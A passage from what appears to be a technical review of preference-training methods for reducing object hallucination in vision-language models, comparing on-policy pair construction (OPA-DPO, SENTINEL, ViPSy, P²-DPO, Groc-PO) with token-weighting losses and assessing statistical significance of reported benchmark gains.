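Evidence suggests that models often fail to use information they have. Chen, Yang and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B about each object it had hallucinated in descriptions of 500 images. Removing from the descriptions the objects it then correctly said were absent reduced the share with a hallucination from 49.0% to 36.0%. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly answered only 66.3% of questions about text in images when its attention was already concentrated on the right area. Attention doesn't prove that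 the model could read the text, but their method, which trains the model on its own answers to altered images, raised the figure to 70.1%.

UE-DPO's extra weight makes the most sense for errors like these, where the information is available but the model doesn't use it. Its uncertainty score can't separate these errors from details the model can't see, but direct questions might. Before giving "other people" more weight, a trainer could ask the model whether anyone is standing in the background, and ask the same about similar scenes with nobody there. If the model can tell the scenes apart, extra weight could help it mention the people in its descriptions. Otherwise, the phrase is better left out or given no extra weight.

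## Building pairs that need no token weights

UE-DPO and the other weighting methods take each preference pair as given and decide which tokens should count more. Several research groups have tried to improve the pairs instead. If two answers differ only where one of them is false, the trainer doesn't need to estimate token weights, because the words they share cancel. In the edited sofa pair, this cancellation let plain DPO put nearly all of the margin on the wrong number, which left little for a token weight to add. Weights can also do harm, as when Cat-PO penalizes a correct "the".

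Plain DPO makes a precise update when the chosen and rejected responses differ by a single word, such as "two" in the chosen response and "three" in the rejected one. Both words follow the same image and the same text, so the difference between their log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits. At that position, DPO raises the logit for "two", lowers the logit for "three" and leaves every other logit alone. A token weight could make this update stronger but not more precise.

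The errors in the rejected answer also have to be ones the model makes. If the rejected answer mentions "ninety dogs", which the model would never write about this photograph, lowering the score for "ninety" does nothing to stop the model from writing "three". The chosen answer should also be one the model could plausibly write. A pair that meets both requirements is called on-policy.

### Why an unfamiliar answer is hard to learn

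Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, argue that success with DPO depends largely on whether the data is on-policy. Their method, On-Policy Alignment DPO (OPA-DPO), appeared at CVPR 2025. The argument starts from the penalty that DPO's objective places on leaving the reference model, which is $\beta$ times the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

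If the reference model gives an answer a probability close to zero and the trained model gives it a substantial one, the ratio of the second probability to the first becomes very large. The penalty grows to infinity as the reference model's probability approaches zero, so Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO can never learn such an answer.

"Never" is too strong for real language models, which give every sequence of tokens some probability. Raising an answer's probability from one in ten billion to one in a hundred adds a modest $0.01\times\log 10^8\approx0.18$ to the divergence. Their definition of on-policy, a probability above some small threshold, is also awkward for long answers. Sixty tokens, each with probability one half, have a joint probability of about $10^{-18}$, even if the answer is typical of the model. The average log-probability per token, which they use in their experiments,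 is a better measure.

DPO multiplies each update by $\sigma(-\beta m)$, where $m$ is the difference between the two log-ratios. This factor starts at 0.5 and shrinks as $m$ grows. Yang and colleagues also argue that an unlikely chosen answer quickly gains a large log-ratio, so the updates become small before the answer is likely enough for the model to write it.

Suppose, for example, that an expert rewrites a description in an unfamiliar style, changing 30 words, including the number of dogs. If each of the 30 gains 1 in log-probability, $m$ reaches 30. With $\beta=0.1$, the factor falls to 0.047, less than a tenth of its starting value. If the correct number started with a probability of 1%, it has risen only to 2.7%, because most of the margin came from the change in style.

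If the expert changes only the number, raising its probability from 1% to 50% adds just 3.9 to $m$, and the factor keeps about four-fifths of its starting value. DPO can therefore learn an unlikely word fairly easily when the rest of the answer stays the same. Yang and colleagues count RLHF-V's corrections among the off-policy methods, but their argument applies much better to full rewrites than to small edits.

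### Fine-tuning on the corrections first

OPA-DPO makes expert corrections more likely before DPO begins. The model answers questions about a set of images. GPT-4V then compares each answer with a reference answer, scores every sentence for hallucination, and corrects the false ones with as few changes as possible. The model trains on the corrected answers and the reference answers by ordinary fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model becomes both the starting point and the reference model for DPO, which uses the original answers as the rejected ones.

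The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. In RLAIF-V, the earlier method in the last row, the model writes both answers and a stronger open model judges which has fewer errors. The AMBER Hal and Object HalBench columns give hallucination rates in percent. For Cover, higher is better.

| Training | Examples | AMBER Hal | AMBER Cover | Object HalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.7 | 51.6 | 55.7 |
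| Fine-tuning step only | 4,800 | 23.2 | 52.8 | 28.0 |
| DPO step only | 4,800 | 22.6 | 48.0 | 23.0 |
| Both steps (OPA-DPO) | 4,800 | 11.6 | 47.9 | 13.0 |
| RLAIF-V | 16,000 | 16.2 | 50.4 | 16.0 |

According to the paper's abstract, OPA-DPO hallucinated less than RLAIF-V by 13.26% on AMBER and 5.39% on Object HalBench. These figures are the differences between the two methods' hallucination rates, divided by the untrained model's rates. In percentage points, the differences are 4.6 and 3.0. RLAIF-V did better on MMHal-Bench, where it hallucinated in 38% of answers compared with 45% for OPA-DPO, and it mentioned more of the objects in the images.

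The smaller number of examples also understates how much information OPA-DPO relies on. Its reference answers are the preferred answers from RLAIF-V's dataset, so it benefits from that project's judging as well as GPT-4V's corrections. Each example provides several comparisons, because the loss contrasts the original answer with both the corrected and the reference answer. Other terms in the loss contrast the image with a partly masked copy and discourage chosen answers from becoming less likely.

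The middle rows of the table are the best evidence for the on-policy argument. Either step alone left hallucinations in about 23% of AMBER descriptions, and using both halved that rate. The 13-billion-parameter model benefited similarly, with a rate of 27.5% after the DPO step alone and 12.8% after both.

Yang and colleagues also looked at 200 answers that GPT-4V had heavily revised. DPO alone barely changed the probabilities of these answers, but the full method raised them considerably. The average divergence from the original model was 0.039 per token after DPO alone and 0.371 after both steps.

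It is less clear that the KL penalty explains the difference. Fine-tuning used a learning rate twenty times that of DPO, which may partly explain why DPO alone moved the model less. The full method also trains on the good answers for longer. A useful control would fine-tune the model on corrected answers about other images, then run DPO on the original pairs. If this worked as well as the full method, the benefit would come from a better starting model rather than from making these particular answers more likely.

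### Starting the comparison at the first false sentence

SENTINEL gets on-policy pairs by having the model write both sides of each pair. Peng, Yang and colleagues presented the method in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (ICCV 2025). It builds on their test of the AMBER researchers' suspicion that errors lead to more errors. When they replaced a false second sentence with one free of hallucinated objects and let the model continue, later sentences contained fewer hallucinated objects and more real ones.

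To build a pair, SENTINEL goes through these steps:

1. The model receives the image, the prompt and any sentences already accepted, and writes several versions of the next sentence.
2. A parser extracts the objects that each version mentions.
3. Two object detectors, Grounding DINO and YOLO World, look for those objects in the image. An object counts as hallucinated if neither finds it and as factual if both do. SENTINEL ignores objects on which they disagree.
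4. A sentence whose objects are all factual becomes the chosen one, and a sentence with a hallucinated object becomes the rejected one.
5. The chosen sentence joins the accepted text, and the process repeats until the description ends.

For the sofa photograph, the accepted text might be "On the sofa sit two dogs and a cat." The model then generates two candidates for the next sentence, "The dogs are lying close together" and "A red lamp stands beside the dogs." The detectors find no lamp, so the second candidate is rejected. Both candidates follow the same accepted text, whose probability cancels exactly in the DPO loss. Peng and colleagues leave it out only to save computation and avoid rounding errors. Their "context-aware" loss is otherwise plain DPO on single sentences.

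The accepted text still matters because it is the context in which the model learns to choose. When Peng and colleagues let hallucinated sentences into it, the trained model hallucinated in 14.3% of Object HalBench answers, compared with 4.3% when they kept them out. Mask-DPO may therefore be less effective because it leaves false sentences in the text as context for later ones.

Training LLaVA-1.5-7B on 8,600 pairs from about 4,000 images cut its hallucination rate from 52.7% to 4.3% on Object HalBench and from 35.5% to 14.6% on AMBER descriptions. Its score on MM-Vet, a test of general ability, rose from 31.0 to 32.6, and its accuracy on questions about text in images stayed at 58.2%. HallusionBench accuracy rose only from 46.9% to 47.6%, which makes sense for a method that checks whether objects exist. Although the detectors never checked counts, the F1 score on AMBER's questions about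 numbers rose from 69.9 to 74.8.

To test whether shared text helps, Peng and colleagues built the same number of pairs from whole descriptions. They wrote the chosen ones sentence by sentence with as few hallucinations as possible and the rejected ones with as many as possible. Standard DPO on these pairs gave a hallucination rate of 10.1% on Object HalBench, more than twice SENTINEL's. This suggests that a comparison works better when it begins at the error. It also shows how much DPO can achieve with whole answers when the gap in truthfulness is large and consistent.

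Another of their experiments gives the on-policy argument only weak support. GPT-4 rewrote both sentences of each pair in a different style, which made them much less likely under the model. The hallucination rate rose from 4.3% to 4.8%, a difference of one or two answers out of 300, and MM-Vet fell by 1.3 points. Unfamiliar wording seems to do little harm when each side of the pair is a single sentence and the contrast between them is clean.

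SENTINEL's pairs are less precise than a one-word edit. In the lamp example, training also lowers the probability of "stands" and "beside" in the rejected sentence, and the chosen sentence describes something else. The method also prefers chosen sentences that mention an object from the accepted text. A model could learn from this to keep describing the dogs and avoid naming anything new, which would reduce hallucinations without improving its vision. But the hallucination rate was still only 4.6% when the chosen sentences mentioned only new objects, so this shortcut can't explain most of the improvement. AMBER's Cover score would help show whether the model takes the shortcut, but the paper doesn't report it.

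### Pairs written with visual hints

When a model writes both answers, they may share an error, and comparing them can't correct it. In *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, Nam and Jeong (2026) try to improve the answers with ViPSy, a method that gives the model hints about the image.

The model writes several captions for a photograph, and an image generator draws a picture from each. A much larger vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, compares each picture with the photograph, notes the objects that appear in both, and combines these notes into a list of visual cues. The model then describes the photograph several times with the cues in its prompt, and the larger model picks the descriptions that fit the photograph best and worst. Plain DPO trains the model on this pair without the cues, so it has to learn to produce the better description from the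 photograph alone.

In Nam and Jeong's tests of LLaVA-1.5-7B, ViPSy lowered AMBER's hallucination rate from 36.8% to 9.6%, compared with 13.6% for SENTINEL and 13.7% for OPA-DPO. This result fits poorly with the strictest version of the argument for better pairs, because ViPSy's two answers are complete descriptions that needn't share any opening text. Good on-policy answers may matter more than nearly identical ones. ViPSy's larger judge may also explain some of the advantage, since it can detect errors in numbers and positions that SENTINEL's detectors don't check.

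The pairs are also less on-policy than they appear, because the model generated them with the cues as input but DPO scores them without the cues. If "a small clock" appeared in the description only because a cue mentioned it, the model may assign those words a very low probability when given only the photograph.

### Do near-identical answers train the model's vision?

Zhang, Li and colleagues, who developed P²-DPO, object to text corrections for a different reason. They divide the model's parameters into a vision-related set, $\theta_1$, and a language-related set. For a given pair, the size of DPO's update to the vision-related set depends on

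$$\Delta=\nabla_{\theta_1}\log\pi_\theta(y_w)-\nabla_{\theta_1}\log\pi_\theta(y_l),$$

where each gradient $\nabla_{\theta_1}$ is the direction that would make that answer more likely. A corrected answer and its original usually draw on the same visual evidence to a similar degree. Zhang and colleagues argue that the two gradients then largely cancel, leaving little signal to improve the model's vision. On this view, the cancellation that makes edited pairs attractive is a weakness.

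The argument has a gap, because two gradients of similar size cancel only if they also point in similar directions. For the edited sofa pair, the gradient of the logit of "two" minus the logit of "three" remains at the number. If the visual parameters affect that difference, training can improve how the model counts. The evidence for the sofa does cancel, but the model had already recognised the sofa. Zhang and colleagues call one of their two supporting propositions heuristic.

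Their concern is still partly reasonable, because the model could learn to make "two" more likely than "three" for every photograph without making better use of the image. A single text correction can't rule this out, and only a varied set of pairs in which "three" is sometimes right would penalise it.

P²-DPO makes pairs by changing the model's visual input. In one type, the model generates the chosen answer with an extra close-up of the region it attends to, and the rejected answer with that region mildly erased. In the other, the chosen answer comes from a clear image and the rejected one from a noisy copy. Neither type requires an outside judge of the answers. The loss adds a term to DPO that favors making the chosen answer more likely when the region is visible. CLIP helps set the balance between the two types of pair.

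On HallusionBench, overall accuracy rose from 48.2% to 55.6%, while plain DPO on human-corrected pairs reached 51.3%. Without the added loss term, accuracy was 53.4%, so the new pairs account for only part of the gain. The method depends on the damaged image producing a worse answer. If the model counts the dogs correctly in both images, or miscounts them in both, it learns nothing about the number from that pair.

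Zhang and colleagues also measured how well the untrained model's preferences matched the pairs. On their scale, where a large negative value indicates off-policy data, the human-corrected pairs averaged −58.5 and the two new types averaged 12.4 and 45.6. Some of this gap reflects selection, because their filter had already removed new pairs whose difference in log-probability fell outside a chosen range.

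### Supervising the steps before the answer

When a question takes several steps to answer, an early mistake can cause later ones. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Groc-PO* by introducing errors into earlier answers about an image. LLaVA-1.5-7B became less accurate on the final question as they added more faulty steps. DPO on the final answer alone would penalise the conclusion without identifying the step that caused the error.

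Groc-PO therefore builds three preference pairs for each image. The first uses a prompt to list the objects and their attributes. The second uses a prompt for a description or an answer about how things relate, and reuses RLHF-V's human corrections. The third uses a reasoning question. Each later prompt includes the chosen answers to the earlier ones, so the model is trained to reason from correct observations. With the sofa photograph, it would learn to list two dogs and a cat before answering a question about how many bowls of food the animals need.

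The full Groc-PO method reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench from 61.4% to 47.0%. Plain DPO on the same 17,199 pairs only reduced it to 60.0%, about one fewer hallucinated answer than before training. The rest of the improvement came with weights that favour later stages and pairs whose two responses the model still separates poorly. Carefully staged pairs therefore aren't always enough for plain DPO, but because these weights apply to whole pairs, the result doesn't show that token weights are necessary.

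The paper's evidence for including the earlier answers is weak for a related reason. Zheng and colleagues compare their full method with a "flattened" version that lacks the earlier answers and apparently the weights too. It would be fairer to compare the flattened version, which had a rate of 61.0%, with plain DPO, which had 60.0%. That difference is again a single answer.

### The outside help that pair construction needs

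Building better pairs still requires credit assignment, but it moves the decision about which text is false from the loss to the data. The table compares the five methods.

| Method | How it decides which answer is better | Text the two answers share | Changes to plain DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPA-DPO | GPT-4V and reference answers | Most of it, in corrected pairs | Fine-tuning first, extra loss terms, sentence weights |
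| SENTINEL | Two object detectors | All earlier sentences | None of substance |
| ViPSy | A 72-billion-parameter judge | None by design | None |
| P²-DPO | The image each answer came from | None by design | Extra loss term, pair weights |
| Groc-PO | GPT-4o and human corrections | Answers to earlier questions | Pair weights |

Mistakes by the detector or judge end up in the pairs. When Peng and colleagues compared detectors, Object HalBench rates were 14.3% with Grounding DINO alone, 12.3% with YOLO World alone and 6.6% with both. With a third detector, OmDet, which often reported objects that weren't there, the rate was 19.3%. Counting uncertain objects as factual also raised SENTINEL's rate from 4.3% to 10.3%. These differences are larger than those between many of the loss functions in this field.

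The most direct attempt to avoid an outside judge is to insert errors deliberately. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's own description as the chosen answer and replaces about a fifth of its sentences to make the rejected one. The model writes the replacements without seeing the image, and each describes an object that often appears with those already mentioned. Any error before the first replacement appears in both answers, so it cancels out and training doesn't reinforce it.

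However, the method only checks that the new object is missing from the original description. If the photograph contains a lamp that the model did not mention, the "false" sentence about a lamp is true, and training makes the model less likely to mention lamps. With about 23,000 pairs, the hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 51.0% to 38.1%, and with 130,000 it fell to 23.2%. SENTINEL's much lower rate with 8,600 pairs suggests that checking the image is worth the effort, although the two papers may have run the test differently.

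### Where token weights could still help

Token weights can help when a long answer has several corrections. Suppose an annotator removes an invented lamp and changes "three dogs" to "two dogs". The model may learn the lamp correction quickly, which widens the margin between the two answers and shrinks the update for the whole pair, including the number it still gets wrong. Extra weight on the number would offset this. SENTINEL avoids the problem by building a separate pair for each sentence, but this requires new samples and checks for every sentence.

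Token weights are also more useful when the answers share little text, as in ViPSy's pairs or ordinary rankings. With plain DPO, the model then has to learn from many examples which differences matter. Weights could help even within the sentences of SENTINEL's pairs, by concentrating the penalty on "lamp" rather than "stands beside".

Results from OPA-DPO suggest that weights can reduce hallucination further even when the pairs are good. Its loss gives more weight to the sentences that GPT-4V marked as hallucinated or misread. When Yang and colleagues removed these weights from the 7B model's training, the hallucination rate rose from 13.0% to 17.0% on Object HalBench and from 11.6% to 12.6% on AMBER. Leaving out the fine-tuning step raised the same rates to 23.0% and 22.6%.

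## Whether token weights help when the training pairs are the same

OPA-DPO's sentence weights reduced hallucination even with carefully built pairs, and most papers that propose token weights report gains over plain DPO. Such a gain is evidence for the weights only if both methods use the same training pairs. Otherwise, better data could explain the entire gain.

The table includes only comparisons where the loss changes and the training pairs are meant to stay the same. Most rows use some version of RLHF-V's human corrections, one uses RLAIF-V's AI-labelled pairs, and Mask-DPO uses text-only answers. One row comes from *CHiP* (Fu, Huangfu and colleagues, ICLR 2025), which adds a segment term and a token term to plain DPO. Higher is better for AMBER F1 and for Mask-DPO's share of true sentences. The other rows show hallucination rates in percent, so lower is better. The last column gives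 an estimate, calculated from the size of each test, of how much the difference could change by chance.

| Weighting | Model and pairs | Test | Plain DPO | Weighted | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF-V | Muffin-13B, corrections | MHumanEval | 57.5 | 55.5 | 5.8 |
| RLHF-V | LLaVA-1.5-7B, corrections | AMBER F1 | 82.1 | 78.5 | 0.4 |
| TPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B, corrections | AMBER F1 | 82.1 | 85.0 | 0.4 |
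| TPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B, corrections | MMHal-Bench | 58.3 | 51.0 | 7.2 |
| TPO | LLaVA-1.5-13B, corrections | AMBER F1 | 86.9 | 88.0 | 0.4 |
| TPO | LLaVA-1.5-13B, corrections | MMHal-Bench | 51.0 | 45.8 | 7.2 |
| TPO | Qwen2-VL-7B, corrections | MMHal-Bench | 28.1 | 18.8 | 6.1 |
| UE-DPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B, corrections | AMBER Hal | 22.9 | 17.4 | 1.8 |
| UE-DPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B, AI-labelled | AMBER Hal | 13.4 | 12.5 | 1.5 |
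| UE-DPO | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, corrections | AMBER Hal | 22.6 | 14.7 | 1.7 |
| CHiP's text terms | LLaVA-1.6-7B, corrections | Object HalBench | 11.0 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| Cat-PO without KL | LLaVA-1.5-7B, corrections | MMHal-Bench | 58.3 | 53.0 | 7.2 |
| Mask-DPO | Llama3.1-8B, text-only | True sentences | 68.4 | 77.5 | 2.4–4.7 |

### How much of this could be chance

For two models with rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ on a test of $n$ items, the standard error of the difference is roughly

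$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

If the two models were equally good, a gap of more than two standard errors would turn up only about one time in twenty.

By that standard, TPO's gains on AMBER's yes/no questions, UE-DPO's gains with the human corrections, and the loss of 3.6 points from RLHF-V's weighting on LLaVA are all too large to attribute to the choice of test items. Mask-DPO's gain of 9.1 points is probably too large as well. Its standard error is 2.4 points if every sentence counts separately, and about 4.7 if the sentences in an answer are always all true or all false. No difference on MMHal-Bench, MHumanEval or Object HalBench in the table reaches two standard errors, and UE-DPO's gain on the AI-labelled pairs is less than one standard error.

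The standard errors for AMBER F1 are likely too small, because the test has about fourteen questions for each image and a model that misreads an image may get several of them wrong. In the extreme case, where a model gets either all or none of an image's questions right, the standard error would be about 1.6 points. TPO's gain of 2.9 points on the 7B model would then be borderline, and its gain of 1.1 points on the 13B model could easily be due to chance.

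For the other tests, the error estimates may be too large because both models answer the same questions, so the uncertainty in the gap between them depends on how often they disagree. With the 7B model, TPO's advantage on MMHal-Bench is seven answers out of 96. If the two models differed on only seven questions, all in TPO's favour, chance would produce a split that uneven about one time in 64. If they differed on 27 questions and TPO did better on 17 of them, its net advantage would still be seven, but chance would produce a split that uneven about one time in four. None of these papers reports the number of disagreements for its hallucination rates.

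Fu and colleagues report something close to it, in which experts compared the full CHiP method with plain DPO on the same 96 questions. The experts preferred CHiP on about 23 questions (24%) and found no difference on 63.5%, which leaves about 12 questions for DPO. If neither method were better, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in eleven.

None of this evidence shows how much results vary between training runs. Gu and colleagues trained every version of TPO with the same random seed, and the UE-DPO paper reports no repeated runs. Gu, Zhang and colleagues average their Mask-DPO results over five replications, but it is unclear whether they repeated the training or only the test.

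UE-DPO's results with five values of $\alpha$, the strength of its weights, give a rough estimate of this variation. If $\alpha$ makes no real difference between 0.20 and 0.40, the AMBER rate varies by about 0.7 points (one standard deviation) from run to run. The five runs average 18.3%, still 4.6 points better than plain DPO, so UE-DPO's gain on the human corrections doesn't depend on picking the best $\alpha$. But two runs of the same method could differ by about as much as UE-DPO's 0.9-point gain on the AI-labelled pairs.

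### RLHF-V's weighting in two laboratories

RLHF-V's weighting did slightly better than plain DPO in the original test but clearly worse in the test by Gu and colleagues. The original test used MHumanEval, where the gap of two percentage points is three answers out of 146. MHumanEval includes the 96 MMHal-Bench questions, on which the two models differed by two answers (52.1% against 54.2%). If both benchmarks used the same human judgements, the weights gave a net improvement of only one answer among the 50 long descriptions, where credit assignment should matter most.

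The weighted version made position errors in 7.5% of answers, against 11.6% for plain DPO, but number errors in 14.4%, against 11.6%. Both made object errors at the same rate. This pattern would fit a fixed weight per token, which favours longer errors. But the differences are only six answers for position and four for number, so this is a hint at most.

Dense DPO also changes more than the weights. It divides each answer's score by $N$, the sum of its weights, whereas plain DPO adds up the log-ratios. In the earlier example with 60 tokens, six of them corrected, $N$ is 84. With $\beta=0.5$, plain DPO starts with a coefficient of 0.25 on every token. Dense DPO starts with

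$$0.25\times\frac{5}{84}\approx0.015$$

on a corrected token and 0.003 on an unchanged one. The "extra" weight on the corrected words is extra only in relation to the other words in the answer.

An optimiser such as Adam can offset much of a uniform reduction, but the division also changes when training levels off. Suppose the corrected words have built up a total log-ratio difference of 6 between the two answers. In plain DPO, the margin is then $0.5\times6=3$, and the factor that scales each update has fallen from 0.5 to 0.047. In dense DPO, the margin is only $0.5\times5\times6/84\approx0.18$, and the factor is still 0.455. Dense DPO therefore continues to train on pairs that plain DPO has almost stopped learning from. A run with $\gamma=1$ would separate the two effects, because it keeps the division and removes the weights, but Yu and colleagues don't report one.

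The second test doesn't isolate the effect of token weights either, because Gu and colleagues trained RLHF-V with the settings from its own paper and trained DPO and TPO with a different set. For the 7B model, RLHF-V had a maximum learning rate of 5e-7 and seven passes through the data, while DPO and TPO had 5e-8 and four passes. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, RLHF-V's weighting had an AMBER F1 of 78.5, compared with 82.1 for plain DPO and 74.3 for the untrained model. On the 13B model, it scored 82.3 and plain DPO scored 86.9.

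The data may differ too. The original RLHF-V experiments used about 1,400 prompts, while TPO used the later release with more than 5,000 pairs. Gu and colleagues describe their baselines as trained on RLHF-V data but don't specify which version this row used. The result suggests that RLHF-V's recipe doesn't automatically transfer to another model, but it can't show that extra weight on corrected words does harm.

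### TPO and the strength of its baseline

The comparison between TPO and plain DPO seems fairer, because both use the same learning rate, number of passes and seed. TPO beat DPO on AMBER F1 with both LLaVA models. It also beat DPO on MMHal-Bench with all three models, by seven, five and nine answers. Together, the three MMHal-Bench gains are stronger evidence than any one of them, although they come from the same 96 questions.

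Sharing a learning rate doesn't guarantee equal tuning, since the best rate for one loss may be too low for another. This seems to have happened in the Qwen2-VL-7B experiment, where Gu and colleagues used a maximum learning rate of 5e-9, a tenth of the rate for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Plain DPO didn't change the model's accuracy or F1 on AMBER, or its scores on two general benchmarks, SEED-Bench and MMBench. They conclude that TPO extracts subtler preferences from the data, but another possibility is that plain DPO had barely trained the model. TPO didn't improve the AMBER scores either, so the main evidence for it on this model is nine MMHal-Bench answers.

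On HallusionBench, TPO's accuracy with LLaVA-1.5-7B was 6.4 points higher than plain DPO's, but the simplest explanation is that a single DPO run came out badly on this test. DPO scored 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.2%, and every variant of TPO beat it easily, even one with its rewards reversed. On the 13B model and on Qwen2-VL, the gain from TPO was only 0.7 points.

Baselines also vary between laboratories. In the V-DPO experiments, training the same LLaVA model with plain DPO on 5,000 human-corrected pairs gave an AMBER F1 of 80.9, 1.2 points below Gu and colleagues' baseline. TPO's 2.9-point advantage is larger than that difference, but not large enough to ignore variation in the baseline.

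Cat-PO's baseline is even weaker. Its DPO row for LLaVA-1.5-7B matches V-DPO's scores on AMBER's description task and TPO's published figures on AMBER's yes/no questions, MMHal-Bench, LLaVA-Bench and SEED-Bench. Zheng and colleagues therefore seem to have compared their method with the combined scores of two models, each from a different laboratory.

### Changing the data did more than changing the weights

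Zhang and colleagues trained the same model with plain DPO and UE-DPO on two datasets, so we can compare the effect of the loss with the effect of the data. The figures are hallucination rates in percent.

| Pairs | Loss | AMBER descriptions | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF-V, 5,700 | Plain DPO | 22.9 | 60 |
| RLHF-V, 5,700 | UE-DPO | 17.4 | 48 |
| RLAIF-V, 16,000 | Plain DPO | 13.4 | 38 |
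| RLAIF-V, 16,000 | UE-DPO | 12.5 | 37 |

Adding token weights (UE-DPO) when training on the human corrections reduced the AMBER rate by 5.5 points. Keeping plain DPO but switching to the RLAIF-V pairs reduced it by 9.5 points, 4.0 more than the weights did, with a standard error of 1.6 on the difference. For anyone who can get the RLAIF-V pairs, switching datasets is probably a better first step than adding token weights.

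The switch to RLAIF-V changed both the quality and the number of pairs. RLAIF-V has nearly three times as many, and the model went through each dataset twice, so it also trained for nearly three times as many steps. Training on a random sample of 5,700 RLAIF-V pairs would show how much of the 9.5 points comes from having more data.

TPO's results also depend heavily on the amount of data. With 1,000 of the human-corrected pairs, its AMBER F1 was 75.3, only 1 point above the untrained model's. With 3,000 it was 83.4, and with all 5,000 it was 85.0. Four of the six baselines with an F1 score in the main table beat the 1,000-pair version, including plain DPO with 5,000 pairs, although Gu and colleagues describe that version as better than most baselines. Their claim of data efficiency is better supported at 3,000 pairs, where TPO beat plain DPO trained on the full set.

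UE-DPO's token weights also helped less with the better dataset. With the human corrections, they removed 24% of the hallucinated descriptions that remained after plain DPO, compared with only 7% with the RLAIF-V pairs. Having fewer hallucinations left to remove would explain a smaller gain in percentage points, but it less easily explains a smaller relative gain. The gains in percentage points differ by 4.6, about twice the standard error of that difference, so the difference could still be partly chance.

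If the decline is real, it is consistent with how UE-DPO weights words. The method gives the most weight to words in the chosen answer that the model gives low scores. People and other models wrote the chosen answers in RLHF-V, so these probably contain many such words. The pairs in RLAIF-V are on-policy, so their chosen answers should contain fewer.

### CHiP's segment and token terms

CHiP combines four losses instead of replacing one with another:

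$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{segment}}+0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{token}}$$

The answer term is plain DPO. The image term compares the same chosen answer under the original image and a noisy copy. The segment term gives extra weight to changed words, following RLHF-V, with $\lambda=3$ for LLaVA-1.6.

Fu and colleagues find the changed words automatically by looking for runs of more than two tokens in the rejected answer that don't occur in the chosen one. In the edited sofa pair, "sofa sit three", "sit three dogs" and "three dogs and" all qualify. Taken literally, this rule gives extra weight to "sofa", "sit", "dogs" and "and" as well as "three", so it locates the error less precisely than a word-by-word comparison.

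The token term doesn't give individual tokens different weights. For each answer, it adds up the KL divergence between the reference model's predictions and the trained model's at every position, then subtracts the rejected answer's total from the chosen answer's. Gradients flow only through the rejected total. As printed, reducing this loss pushes the trained model further from the reference model on the rejected answer, regardless of which words are false. *CAT-PO* (Zheng et al.) similarly describes the term as auxiliary and points out that it doesn't take the image into account.

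The ablation removes terms one or two at a time. Both columns show hallucination rates for LLaVA-1.6-7B.

| Terms in the loss | Object HalBench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Answer (plain DPO) | 11.0 | 43.8 |
| Answer, image | 9.8 | 41.7 |
| Answer, segment, token | 9.2 | 42.4 |
| Answer, image, token | 8.6 | 40.6 |
| Answer, image, segment | 6.1 | 40.8 |
| All four | 4.9 | 39.6 |

The segment term seems the more useful of the two text terms. Adding it to the answer and image terms lowered the Object HalBench rate by 3.7 points, compared with 1.2 for the token term. Without the image term, however, the segment and token terms together lowered the rate by only 1.8 points compared with plain DPO. Perhaps the segment weights work better once the model attends more to the image, but this apparent interaction could easily be noise. A difference of 3.7 points is about eleven answers out of 300,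 or 1.7 standard errors, and 1.8 points is five or six answers.

The ablation also omits the most relevant comparison, which is plain DPO with only the segment term added. That comparison would itself need a control, because a segment term with $\lambda=3$ strengthens the training signal as well as redistributing it across tokens. As in RLHF-V, CHiP divides the segment score by the total weight, so this term continues to change the model after the plain DPO term has levelled off. Fu and colleagues could test for this by adding an equally large, normalised term that gives every token the same weight. They also chose $\lambda$ using results on AMBER, while plain DPO had no comparable setting to adjust.

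### Weighting the top half of the tokens

Most of these experiments compare training with token weights to training without them, so they can't show whether the weights have to be on particular words. Zheng and colleagues come closer to testing this with Cat-PO by changing which tokens in the chosen answers receive weights.

An early experiment applied DPO only to the half of the chosen tokens with the highest scores for attention and similarity to the image. This improved AMBER F1 and the MMHal-Bench hallucination rate over ordinary DPO, and using all the weighted tokens improved both further. These results suggest that the low-scoring half contributes something, though little, which is a reason to prefer soft weights to a hard cut-off.

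The later ablation is harder to interpret. Zheng and colleagues write that performance improves steadily as the weighted share rises from 30% to 50% to 100%, but then describe the gain at 50% as smaller than the gain at 30%. They may mean that the extra 20% of tokens added less than the first 30%. They plot the MMHal-Bench scores as curves without giving exact numbers, and the test has 96 questions, so a difference of one or two answers can reverse the order.

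Another Cat-PO experiment weighted either the top 30% or the bottom 30% of tokens by score, and weighting the top 30% worked much better. This is the most relevant of the published experiments because both versions weight the same number of tokens. However, the top 30% also receive larger weights, since Cat-PO's weight for a chosen token rises with its score. Swapping the values, so that the low-scoring tokens get the large weights, would test the effect of placement alone.

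The results are also sensitive to small changes in the formula. Learning the mixture of the three scores during training gave an MMHal-Bench rate of 50%, compared with 42% for the fixed mixture. The difference is about eight answers, which is larger than the gap between plain DPO and Cat-PO without its KL term.

### Which side of the pair carries the gain

Preference training can reinforce false words in the chosen answer and penalise true words in the rejected one. If one of these errors does more harm than the other, methods could weight tokens in only the answer where it occurs. Gu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both tested token weights on each answer separately, using LLaVA-1.5-7B. The UE-DPO columns show hallucination rates for AMBER descriptions.

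| Side with weights or rewards | TPO, AMBER F1 | TPO, MMHal-Bench | UE-DPO, human corrections | UE-DPO, AI-labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (plain DPO) | 82.1 | 58.3 | 22.9 | 13.4 |
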